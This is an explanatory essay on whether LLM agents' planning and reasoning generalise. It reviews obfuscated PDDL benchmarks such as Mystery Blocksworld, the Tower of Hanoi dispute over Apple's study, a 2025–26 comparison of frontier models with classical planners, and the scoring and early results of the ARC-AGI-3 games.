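# Whether planning and reasoning abilities in LLM agents generalise beyond the tasks they are deployed on

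## What it means for an agent's abilities to generalise

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An LLM agent is an LLM that acts in a loop. It receives an observation, chooses an action to take through a tool, receives the result, and continues until it finishes the task or runs out of time. For example, an agent asked to find a blue raincoat under £40 might search a shop's website, read the results, set a price filter and open a product page. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. In this example, it turns the model's text into clicks and shortens each web page to fit the model's input limit.

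An agent's ability generalises if it holds up on tasks other than those it was trained or measured on. This matters because companies judge agents by test scores and then use them for work that the tests did not contain. *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, a Meta study by Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), cites several earlier findings of sizable gaps between agents' results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and their performance on office work. Generalisation also matters for forecasts of AI risk. In the blog series *General Reasoning in LLMs*, a writer who signs as eggsyntax argues that if LLMs cannot do certain kinds of reasoning at all, and neither larger models nor better surrounding software fixes this, then dangerous AI is at least one significant breakthrough away.

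### Planning and reasoning

Planning means choosing a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes a box across a grid to a target square. A push into the wrong corner leaves the box stuck for good, so the player has to work out the later pushes before making the first.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) distinguishes knowing which actions exist, what each requires and what each changes from assembling that knowledge into a sequence that will run even where the steps interfere with each other. A wedding checklist (book a venue, hire a caterer, send the invitations) shows the knowledge, but it doesn't account for a venue that admits only its own caterers. Kambhampati thinks many papers that claimed planning ability for LLMs had mistaken this kind of general knowledge for a plan that can be carried out.

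*LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), a paper on checking blockchain programs, gives a workable definition of reasoning as splitting a task into intermediate steps, evaluating the partial conclusions and combining them into an answer. For example, to work out whether three colleagues can meet on Thursday, one lists the hours when each is free, strikes out the clashes and sees what is left. The opening post of the eggsyntax series, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, defines general reasoning as careful step-by-step thinking plus the ability to apply it in novel situations, and most of the dispute is about the second part.

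The reasoning a model writes on its way to an answer may be a poor guide to whether its abilities generalise. In *Position*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) report training models on mazes, each paired with a record of the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it. When they instead trained models on records swapped so that each described the wrong maze, the models found correct paths about as often, or more often. These models were built for the experiment and were not commercial LLMs, but the result is a good reason to look at how models perform on new tasks rather than at how sensible their written reasoning looks.

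### Three ways for a task to be new

In-domain generalisation is success on new tasks of the kind an agent was trained or tested on. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that learned to shop on Amazon and then shops on eBay. Cross-domain generalisation is success on tasks with substantially different rules, tools or goals, such as mathematics problems for the shopping agent.

An intermediate case is a task that keeps its logic but changes its appearance. Replacing the words "box", "wall" and "push" in Sokoban with random strings, for example, leaves every legal move legal, and a conventional planning program solves the renamed puzzle as easily as the original. An agent that relied on what people have written about boxes and walls would do worse.

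*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) ranks generalisation by degree. Local generalisation covers new cases from a known range, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a whole field of activity, including situations the system's designers did not foresee. The standard example is making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation covers new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Chollet doubted that any AI system of 2019 had reached even the broad level.

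It is often hard to tell which kind of novelty a test has for an LLM, because that depends on the training data, which are vast and mostly unpublished. A researcher can invent a game they believe is new when the training data already contain a dozen similar ones. Looking back on the question after 18 months, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* still identifies no good account of what counts as inside or outside an LLM's training distribution.

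Human intuition is not a great guide either. According to the post, people expect a general intelligence to manage whatever people find easy. Yet people find seven-dimensional noughts and crosses extremely hard to play in their heads, even though its rules are simple, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason.

### What a score measures

A test draws its tasks from a task distribution: a range of tasks together with how often each kind turns up. For an agent *A* and a distribution *D*, the score is an estimate of

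S(A, D) = Σ p(x) · P(A succeeds at x),

where the sum runs over the tasks *x* in *D* and p(x) is the frequency of each. In words, it is the chance that the agent completes a task picked at random from that distribution. *A* here means the model and its harness together.

The frequency of each type of task can substantially affect an agent's overall success rate. An agent that completes 95% of form-filling tasks and 45% of scheduling tasks would score 90% on a test with nine form-filling tasks for every scheduling task. With the same abilities, it would score 70% in an office where the two are equally common.

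Transfer is how an agent's score changes when its tasks come from another distribution *D′* instead of *D*. A drop in score can mean that the agent's skill is narrow or that the new tasks are harder, and a comparison with people can help distinguish the two. Suppose an agent gets 90% on the tasks it was built for and 60% on a new set, while people who try both sets go from 95% to 65%. Both lose 30 points, and the obvious explanation is that the new tasks are harder. Measured in odds (successes per failure), the people lose more. Their odds fall from 19 to about 1.9, a factor of ten, while the agent's fall from 9 to 1.5, a factor of six. If the people had stayed at 95%, the agent's drop would need an explanation specific to the agent.

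If an agent does worse on new tasks, that alone does not show that its skill is narrow, because the new tasks may also be harder. Comparing its drop with people's can rule out only that explanation, and only to the extent that the new tasks are about as unfamiliar to the people as to the agent. Equal drops do not show general ability either, since the agent and the people may be failing at different tasks for different reasons.

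### Where a high score can come from

An agent may score 90% because it plans and reasons well in general. There are at least four other routes to the same number.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data. Kambhampati illustrates the problem with the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first time an interviewer asked it, the answer may have shown something about the candidate's analytical skill. Now it mostly shows whether the candidate has studied lists of interview questions, and an LLM can take in far more of those lists than any candidate.

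Training on similar tasks can raise an agent's test score even when no answers have leaked. A developer who expects a shopping test can build thousands of simulated shops for the model to practise in. The model gains real skill at shopping, but that skill may not carry over to other tasks. Chollet writes that unlimited training data or built-in knowledge lets developers "buy" any level of skill at a given task, which hides how well the system would cope elsewhere.

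The harness can also contribute to an agent's success. Suppose an engineer studies some Sokoban levels and writes a harness that blocks every push into a corner, and the model then solves levels it has never encountered. This counts as what Chollet calls system-centric generalisation, which requires only that the situation be new to the system. Developer-aware generalisation requires that it be new to the developer as well, so by that standard much of the credit goes to the engineer. This concern does not apply to a harness that merely stores notes for any kind of task, because it contains no knowledge of the test.

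Finally, the grader may be lenient. A test records measured task completion, the share of tasks that a grader marks as done, and a grader that checks whether a spreadsheet contains a total may not check whether the total is right. People can also be lenient unintentionally. Kambhampati cites Clever Hans, the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. If a person who knows the right answer keeps prompting until the model produces it, that person has supplied the judgement the test was supposed to measure.

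### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a given range of tasks, rather than how skilled it already is. His definition takes into account the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks that neither could have prepared for, the one that becomes more skilled is the more intelligent.

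The distinction between skill at a task and the general ability to learn matters much more for machines than for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have used some general ability to learn it. We can't infer this ability from a chess program's play, because its programmers may have worked out how to play well and built that knowledge into the program.

In Chollet's formalism, an "intelligent system" takes in experience and produces a "skill program", a frozen set of abilities for one task, and only the skill program is evaluated. An LLM agent fits this scheme awkwardly. One can treat the whole training process as the intelligent system and the released model as the skill program. But an agent that works out an unfamiliar game's rules while playing is acquiring a skill, so the agent looks like the intelligent system. The formalism can describe either case, but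 an efficiency figure for an "LLM agent" is ambiguous unless the evaluator specifies whether the experience counted is the few minutes of play or the years of text used in training.

Chollet did not claim that his definition of intelligence was the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, supports the definition but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to efficient learning. Chollet also grants that plain task scores are appropriate when the specified task is all that anyone wants from the system. A firm that will only ever need invoices sorted can test an agent on invoices. That test is not enough to justify letting the agent negotiate with suppliers.

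### Three positions on what LLMs have

Kambhampati and his colleagues hold that LLMs mostly retrieve learned patterns, which Kambhampati calls "universal approximate retrieval". He means that an LLM, unlike a database that returns a stored record exactly, rebuilds a plausible continuation word by word, and the result can look new without any reasoning behind it. Their paper *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) concludes that an LLM should propose candidate plans and a separate, reliable program should check them. If they are right, performance will suffer when a puzzle's familiar words are replaced but its logic stays the same.

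The position has since had to account for much better models. Kambhampati and colleagues treat it as beyond dispute that training models to write long intermediate text improves their answers. They describe this training as compiling the signal from an external checker into the model's parameters. Kambhampati had already said that ordinary fine-tuning on planning problems only converts planning into retrieval. The view risks becoming unfalsifiable, since almost any success after training could be counted as retrieval. It is most useful when tied to a prediction that can fail. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, report that the latest models overturn the older finding that LLMs cannot reliably solve even simple planning tasks.

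A second camp thinks that LLMs have general abilities but use them unreliably. Eggsyntax began a series of posts in June 2024 with serious doubts about whether LLMs could reason generally. That November, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) revised this view, after OpenAI's o1-preview did far better on the puzzles that eggsyntax had considered most damaging to LLMs. Eggsyntax still expected errors and inconsistency, and claimed only that the best evidence against any general reasoning no longer held.

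A calculation that the first post takes from the AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken shows how unreliability can look like inability. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 15-step task with probability 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. At 99% per step, the probability rises to 86%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects one, and these assumptions may not hold for real agents. Still, it gives the view a distinct prediction, that failures should become more common as the number of steps grows, whether or not the wording is familiar.

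*General Reasoning in LLMs* now treats as answered the question of whether the LLM architecture imposes a fundamental limit. It gives 80% confidence that LLMs will come to do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as most people do, provided progress continues as expected. Someone could accept the whole series and still not know whether to trust a particular agent with a particular new job.

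The third position replaces a single ability with a profile of partly separate skills. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores models on ten components taken from a leading theory of human cognition, each worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-5 gets 57 out of 100, with full marks on two components and zero on another. *SkillEval* (2026) argues that single scores hide such variation, and instead estimates a model's proficiency in each skill. *AwarenessBench* (2026) likewise finds marked differences between cognitive functions within the same model. On this view, whether an agent copes with a new task depends on which skills the task requires, so an agent with a high average score may still fail a task that needs one of its weak skills.

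It is debatable how separate the skills are. *Benchmark Profiling* (2025) calls abilities "correlated but separable factors", but its ten abilities were chosen in advance to be distinct, so their separateness is partly assumed. On *GIM* (2026), however, a test whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, models that did well overall did well in most of the seven categories, and the differences between categories were small compared with those between models.

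## Planning puzzles with the familiar names removed

Since 2022, researchers have tested Kambhampati's retrieval view by renaming everything in a planning puzzle and measuring how far LLMs' scores fall. For about two years the scores collapsed, much as the view predicts, but the strongest recent model loses only a small part of its score.

### How PDDL describes a puzzle

The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) is the standard formal language for planning problems, and it describes each problem in two files. The domain file lists the available actions and the kinds of fact that can be true or false. The task file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the facts that must hold at the end. A planner is a program that searches for a plan, a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to the required ones.

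Blocksworld is the usual teaching example. A hand that can hold one block at a time rearranges stacks of blocks on a table, using four actions: pick up, put down, stack and unstack. Here is the action for picking a block up from the table, where ?x stands for any block:

```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x)
               (not (clear ?x))
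               (not (ontable ?x))
               (not (handempty))))
```

The precondition lists what must be true beforehand: nothing sits on top of the block, the block is on the table, and the hand is empty. The effects list what changes. The hand now holds the block, and the three facts in the precondition stop being true.

Obfuscation replaces every meaningful name with a random string. With the strings that Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, used for their tests, the same action looks like this:

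```
(:action u64y1a9apusmslxb
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (tv30k33pzoulq16w ?x) (af9tse23ljclsqad ?x)
                     (cql4o62p1yeke3ok))
  :effect (and (a46zhwykn6jvbabk ?x)
               (not (tv30k33pzoulq16w ?x))
               (not (af9tse23ljclsqad ?x))
               (not (cql4o62p1yeke3ok))))
```

A symbolic planner only checks whether strings match. It keeps a list of the facts that currently hold, looks for actions whose preconditions are all on the list, and adds or deletes facts as those actions specify. Each random string replaces the same name everywhere, so every arrangement of blocks has exactly one counterpart in the renamed puzzle, with the same moves available. Swapping the names therefore turns any plan for one version into a plan for the other.

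An LLM's training data includes a great deal of text about blocks. If a blue block sits on an orange one and the goal is to have the orange one on top, the plan is to unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one. Most people could write that plan without looking at the preconditions. After renaming, the only way to find the four steps is to trace which action produces the facts that another action requires, so a system that relies on associations with the word "block" should fail.

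### Mystery Blocksworld

Drew McDermott put disguised puzzles into the International Planning Competition in 1998 to check that the competing planners worked for any domain. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) brought this method to LLMs in *PlanBench*. They objected that most claims about LLM planning rested on common-sense tasks, where nobody can tell planning from recall. PlanBench contains about 26,250 prompts built from Blocksworld and a parcel-delivery domain. A program generates the problems and checks the answers, so no human has to judge whether a plan looks sensible.

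Some prompts replace the names in Blocksworld with random strings. Others, known as Mystery Blocksworld, replace them with misleading English words. For example, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony".

OpenAI's GPT-4 did very badly on both disguised versions. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave it 600 problems with three to five blocks. It solved 210 with the ordinary names, 1 with the misleading words and 0 with the random strings. Of 50 people who each tried one ordinary problem, 39 produced a valid plan. They did not try the disguised versions, and although they would surely have done worse on those too, how much worse is unknown.

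In two follow-up experiments, GPT-4 still did poorly on disguised problems when given help. In the 2023 study, an automatic checker sent it error messages for up to 15 rounds on problems it had failed. GPT-4 repaired its plans for 41 of 50 ordinary problems but only 5 of 50 disguised ones. In the 2024 study, the prompt included a full dictionary from the misleading words back to blocks and hands. GPT-4 scored 10%, compared with about 35% on ordinary problems, which suggests that unfamiliar words were not the whole difficulty. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024), a model fine-tuned on planning problems scored 0% on obfuscated Blocksworld and tended to answer with the original action names.

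The first large improvement came in September 2024 with o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Valmeekam and colleagues found that it solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. No earlier model they tested had reached 5% on the misleading version. The drop from 52.8% to 37.3% is hard to interpret because the random-string prompts also switched from plain English to PDDL, and in 2023 that switch alone had halved GPT-4's score on ordinary Blocksworld.

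They still doubted o1-preview's reliability. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that used ordinary names and needed at least 20 steps each. When they gave it 100 problems with contradictory goals, it correctly called 27% of them impossible and invented a complete plan for 54%. They also suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of o1-preview's reasoning, which may have lowered its scores.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

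The drop on larger problems became the main subject of a heated debate in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) kept the familiar names but made the puzzles bigger. They tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens (words or word fragments) per answer. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. Just before that point, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their token limits. The study concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks".

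One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player must first move the other N − 1 disks out of the way, and afterwards must move them all back on top. So the number of moves M satisfies

M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1,

which gives M(N) = 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the answer, while the rule for choosing the next move stays as simple as before.

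Imagine a model that writes each move correctly 99.9% of the time, never corrects a slip, and spends ten tokens on a move, a figure from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, the best-known reply to the Apple study. Its results would look like this:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a flawless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
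| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

The model's skill at each move is the same in every row, but anyone who saw only the last column would think its reasoning had collapsed at around ten disks. At thirteen disks, the complete answer no longer fits in 64,000 tokens, so even a perfect model would score zero.

This shows that a length limit can look like a reasoning limit, but not that it caused these failures. Lawsen acknowledges in the revised reply that most of the models failed before nine disks, where the answer takes about 5,000 tokens. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens and found that no answer hit the limit. Lawsen's fallback explanation is that the models stop early to keep their answers short, and the reply cites an output that broke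 off with a remark about not making the answer too long. That may account for some failures and accumulated slips may account for others, but nobody has properly separated either from a failure to reason.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials for a firm figure. The models therefore had the algorithm, but the Tower of Hanoi program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so recall explains their success about as well as reasoning does.

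The objection to River Crossing, another of Apple's puzzles, is much more damaging. Pairs of actors and agents must cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with a boat that holds k people has a solution if and only if k is at least 4 or there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat that holds three people, so every puzzle with six or more pairs was impossible, but they marked the models wrong for not solving them.

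### 360 new tasks for the strongest models

Corrêa and colleagues tested long plans and disguised names together in a study first posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 for each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with a maximum of five in PlanBench, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

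Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had no tools and one attempt per task. The validation program VAL then executed every plan and rejected any with an illegal step or a missed goal. For comparison, three classical planners each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The best of them, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234 tasks. Obfuscation does not affect it, so the same score applies to the original and obfuscated versions.

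| Model | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |

Every model that could solve any of the puzzles did worse when random strings replaced the familiar names, so the names still help. But the model solved 231 of 360 puzzles with random strings, so it is hard to argue that it depends on the names. GPT-4 had earlier lost almost all of its ability to solve the puzzles when the names were removed, even though those puzzles had at most five blocks.

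The table also shows that a stronger model can lose more when the names are changed. GPT-5 solved 44 more ordinary tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but most of that lead disappeared under obfuscation, so the ordinary scores overstate how much the two models differ on unfamiliar material.

Long answers were less of a barrier than the Apple results might suggest. Several plans ran to more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 produced a valid plan of 1,729 steps for a lift-scheduling task, which is longer than the Tower of Hanoi solution for ten disks. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote far more reasoning when the names were removed and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, which may explain part of its small drop in performance.

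The claim that Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the best planner deserves some caution. The results by domain are very uneven:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Did Gemini identify the disguised domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile (robots painting a floor) | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
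| Transport (parcel delivery) | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic (lift scheduling) | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

Gemini's lead comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions. On the other six domains, it solved 156 tasks and Scorpion Maidu solved 181, so a competition with a different mix of domains could have had a different winner. Chance also affects the scores, because each model had a single attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks after obfuscation than before, presumably by chance, since replacing names with random strings should not make the tasks easier.

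### Did the model see through the disguise?

A model might recognise a disguised puzzle as Sokoban and then use what it has learned about Sokoban. Corrêa and colleagues looked for this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone. For example, it recognised Sokoban from a grid in which one object pushes others. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

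On the four domains it did not identify, the model solved 7 fewer tasks out of 141 than it had with ordinary names (4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer by domain). On the four it identified, the net loss was also 7, out of 104. The losses were no smaller on the domains the model identified, which suggests that identifying them had not raised its score on the obfuscated tasks.

This is good evidence, but it depends on the written reasoning showing what the model recognised. In the maze experiments by Kambhampati and colleagues, models reached correct answers with reasoning text that described the wrong maze, so Gemini may have used a familiar structure without naming it.

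A bigger reservation is that the new tasks came from existing domains. All eight domains were public before these models existed, and researchers have been publishing work on lift scheduling as a planning problem since 2000. A model with enough practice at such problems could have learned how they work in a way that still applies when the names change. That would fit Kambhampati's description of training as compiling a checker's signal into the model. The experiment rules out heavy dependence on names, but to rule out dependence on familiar kinds of problem, someone would have to invent new domains and test the models on them before publishing the domains.

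### When only the vocabulary changes

A small experiment in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) shows the effect of names more cleanly, in a weaker model. It replaced 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the predicate and action names in 40 Blocksworld tasks, while keeping the tasks, legal moves and shortest solutions the same. Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model, solved 67.5% of the tasks with the original names, then 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% as more names were replaced.

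With 40 tasks, the 95% intervals are wide, running from 52% to 80% with no renaming and from 26% to 55% with full renaming. The rise at the end is too small to be meaningful, but the overall fall is substantial. Structural difficulty cannot explain the fall, because the structure of the tasks stayed the same.

They also found that structural difficulty, measured as the length of the shortest plan, is easy to estimate without an LLM. They used a decades-old shortcut in which facts stay true once they become true. The predictions ranked tasks almost in the right order, with an average correlation of 0.93 across three domains. A firm could therefore estimate fairly easily how structurally hard a planning task is, but to know whether its LLM will solve the task, it would need results from that particular model on that particular vocabulary.

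This result is compatible with Gemini's loss of only 5.7% if models depend less on names as they improve. Qwen 2.5-72B is a much weaker planner than Gemini, and among the models Corrêa and colleagues tested, those that solved the fewest tasks also tended to lose the largest share of them when names were changed. It would be wrong to apply Gemini's figure to LLMs in general, because many deployed agents run on smaller and cheaper models.

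Qwen never refused a task, and its extra failures under renaming came from malformed actions and actions that were not allowed at that point. The malformed actions may simply be copying errors, since strings like "tv30k33pzoulq16w" are hard to reproduce hundreds of times. Obfuscation therefore probably tests careful transcription as well as reasoning. To that extent, the drops in performance in all of these studies overstate how much the models rely on meaning.

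### The case for a dedicated planner

Even if LLMs can plan, it may be silly to use them for it. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues paid about $42 per hundred problems for o1-preview, which took an average of 40 seconds on ordinary problems and 111 seconds on problems with random strings for names. Fast Downward, a free classical planner, solved all of them on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each. The gap remains in the study by Corrêa and colleagues, where the planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory to run.

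Classical planners also guarantee that any plan they return will work if the PDDL description is right, and many guarantee that they will eventually find a plan if one exists. A checker such as VAL can provide the first guarantee for an LLM by rejecting bad plans, but nothing guarantees that the LLM will eventually find a plan that works. Planners also keep a decisive advantage when the task requires the shortest possible plan.

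*The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper by Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, proposes using a symbolic planner to set the overall sequence and call an LLM agent for each step. For a conference trip, the planner would set the order as a flight, then a hotel, then a taxi. The agent would search the booking sites and pick a flight that suits the budget, a loosely specified job of the kind planners are bad at. A monitoring module checks the result after every booking. If the agent has booked a flight that lands after the hotel's check-in closes, the module updates the PDDL description and the planner makes a new plan.

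The paper justifies this partly by saying that the best models are still limited at long plans. The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro weaken that premise, but not the arguments from cost and guarantees. However, somebody has to write the PDDL description, and the planner's guarantee is worthless if the description leaves out the check-in time. The monitoring also depends on agents accurately reporting what happened, and Daneshi and colleagues expect some of those reports to be wrong.

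### What the test leaves out

PDDL tasks give the solver unusually favourable conditions. They state every relevant fact and rule, nothing changes unless the solver acts, and each action has exactly the effects listed. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any valid plan, however roundabout. In Blocksworld, Gemini often unstacked every block onto the table and rebuilt everything from scratch, which is safe and easy, but the extra moves would be expensive in a warehouse.

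Their models also did not act as agents, since each one read a complete description and returned a complete plan without seeing the result of any action. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues compared the two ways of working in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*. They described 50 tasks in ordinary English and marked the results against PDDL that the models could not see. In one condition, a model had to return a whole plan. In the other, an agent acted step by step through tools and could inspect the current state at any time, but a single illegal action ended the attempt.

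The best result fell from 78% of the solvable tasks when agents wrote whole plans to 40% when they acted step by step. Acting step by step should be no harder, because an agent can ask for the full description, work out a complete plan and then carry it out, and the researchers set the limit on tool calls high enough to allow this. The agents mostly acted without looking at the state first, and illegal actions ended most of the failed attempts. Ten of the 50 tasks were impossible, and the systems recognised this in fewer than 10% of their attempts at them.

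The four models in that comparison included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is far weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, so stronger systems may not show a drop of the same size. But harder tasks don't explain the drop, because the agents could have matched their own offline scores with an approach that was available to them but that they didn't use.

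## Unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games released in March 2026, comes with no stated rules or goals, unlike the PDDL puzzles, which give all of them in advance. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. At launch, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on private games from the set, or 99.9% with OpenAI's own memory features switched on. People disagree about how to interpret the gap between the last two scores.

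### How the games work

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, set up its own studio to build the games (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). It published 25, uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps 55 more for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules, so training a model on the public games should improve its performance little on the private ones.

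At each turn the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and responds with one action, either a key press, an undo or a click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of real things and conventions such as green for "go", and assumed only a basic understanding of objects, space and motion. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. A model gets no tools and is told little more than that it is playing a game and its goal is to win.

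*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of a public game called ls20. The player carries a symbol through a maze and has to make it match a target. Some markers on the floor rotate the symbol or change its colour. Every move uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once.

ARC Prize divides what a player must do into four components. In ls20, exploration means stepping on a marker to see what happens. Modelling means turning the result into a rule, such as "this marker rotates my symbol". Goal-setting means working out, without being told, that the symbol has to match the target. Planning and execution means finding a route that passes the right markers before the energy runs out, and changing it if something unexpected happens.

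The designers wanted each game to be unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. To check that two games in the set differed, they asked whether a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. No comparable check exists for whether a game resembles something in a model's training data.

### How the scoring works

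The score for a level compares the number of actions a typical successful player needed, *h*, with the number the agent took, *a*:

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

If the person needed 10 actions and the agent took 20, the agent gets 25%. If it took 100, it gets 1%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try things at random until something works. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

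The cap of 1.15 comes from ARC Prize's published scoring rules. *ARC-AGI-3* prints an equation that applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115% as the maximum. Official runs stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions. The lowest possible score for a finished level is therefore 4%, and the agent in the last example would score nothing because it would get only 50 actions.

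Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score zero. Suppose a game has six levels, and an agent matches the human pace on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth (which earns 0.25 for that level) and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 21, or 33%. Being faster than the human baseline on one level can make up for being slow on another, but not for unfinished levels, because the score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

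The human baseline has changed since launch. In March, *h* came from the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder reported, and level scores were capped at 100%. On 14 April, ARC Prize switched to the median of the players who finished the level (the slower of the middle two if their number is even) and raised the cap. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a lucky early choice could decide the second-best player's count. Under the old cap, a player who beat the baseline on all but one level would also score below 100% overall. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and models.

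ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. A typical person does not finish all of them. On the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only 2 of 14 people finished the game bp35, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for its last level. Many of the players who didn't finish may have given up early, since half of the unsuccessful attempts across all the games tested ended within six minutes, although players had about 20.

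The forum writer momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize chose its measure to get the result it wanted. In momom2's view, the baseline comes only from people who succeeded, and the formula lowers the score of anyone slower. This is a fair objection to the headline comparison, since an average member of the public would score well below 100%. But the models of March 2026 still did poorly. A finished level earns at least 4%, so a model that scored 0.50% can have finished at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

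### From under 1% to 62.7%

These are official results on private games, with the same basic harness for every model:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.40% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

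The gap between the last two models is partly due to different reasoning effort settings. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test Opus 5 at "high" effort. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 54.8% at "high".

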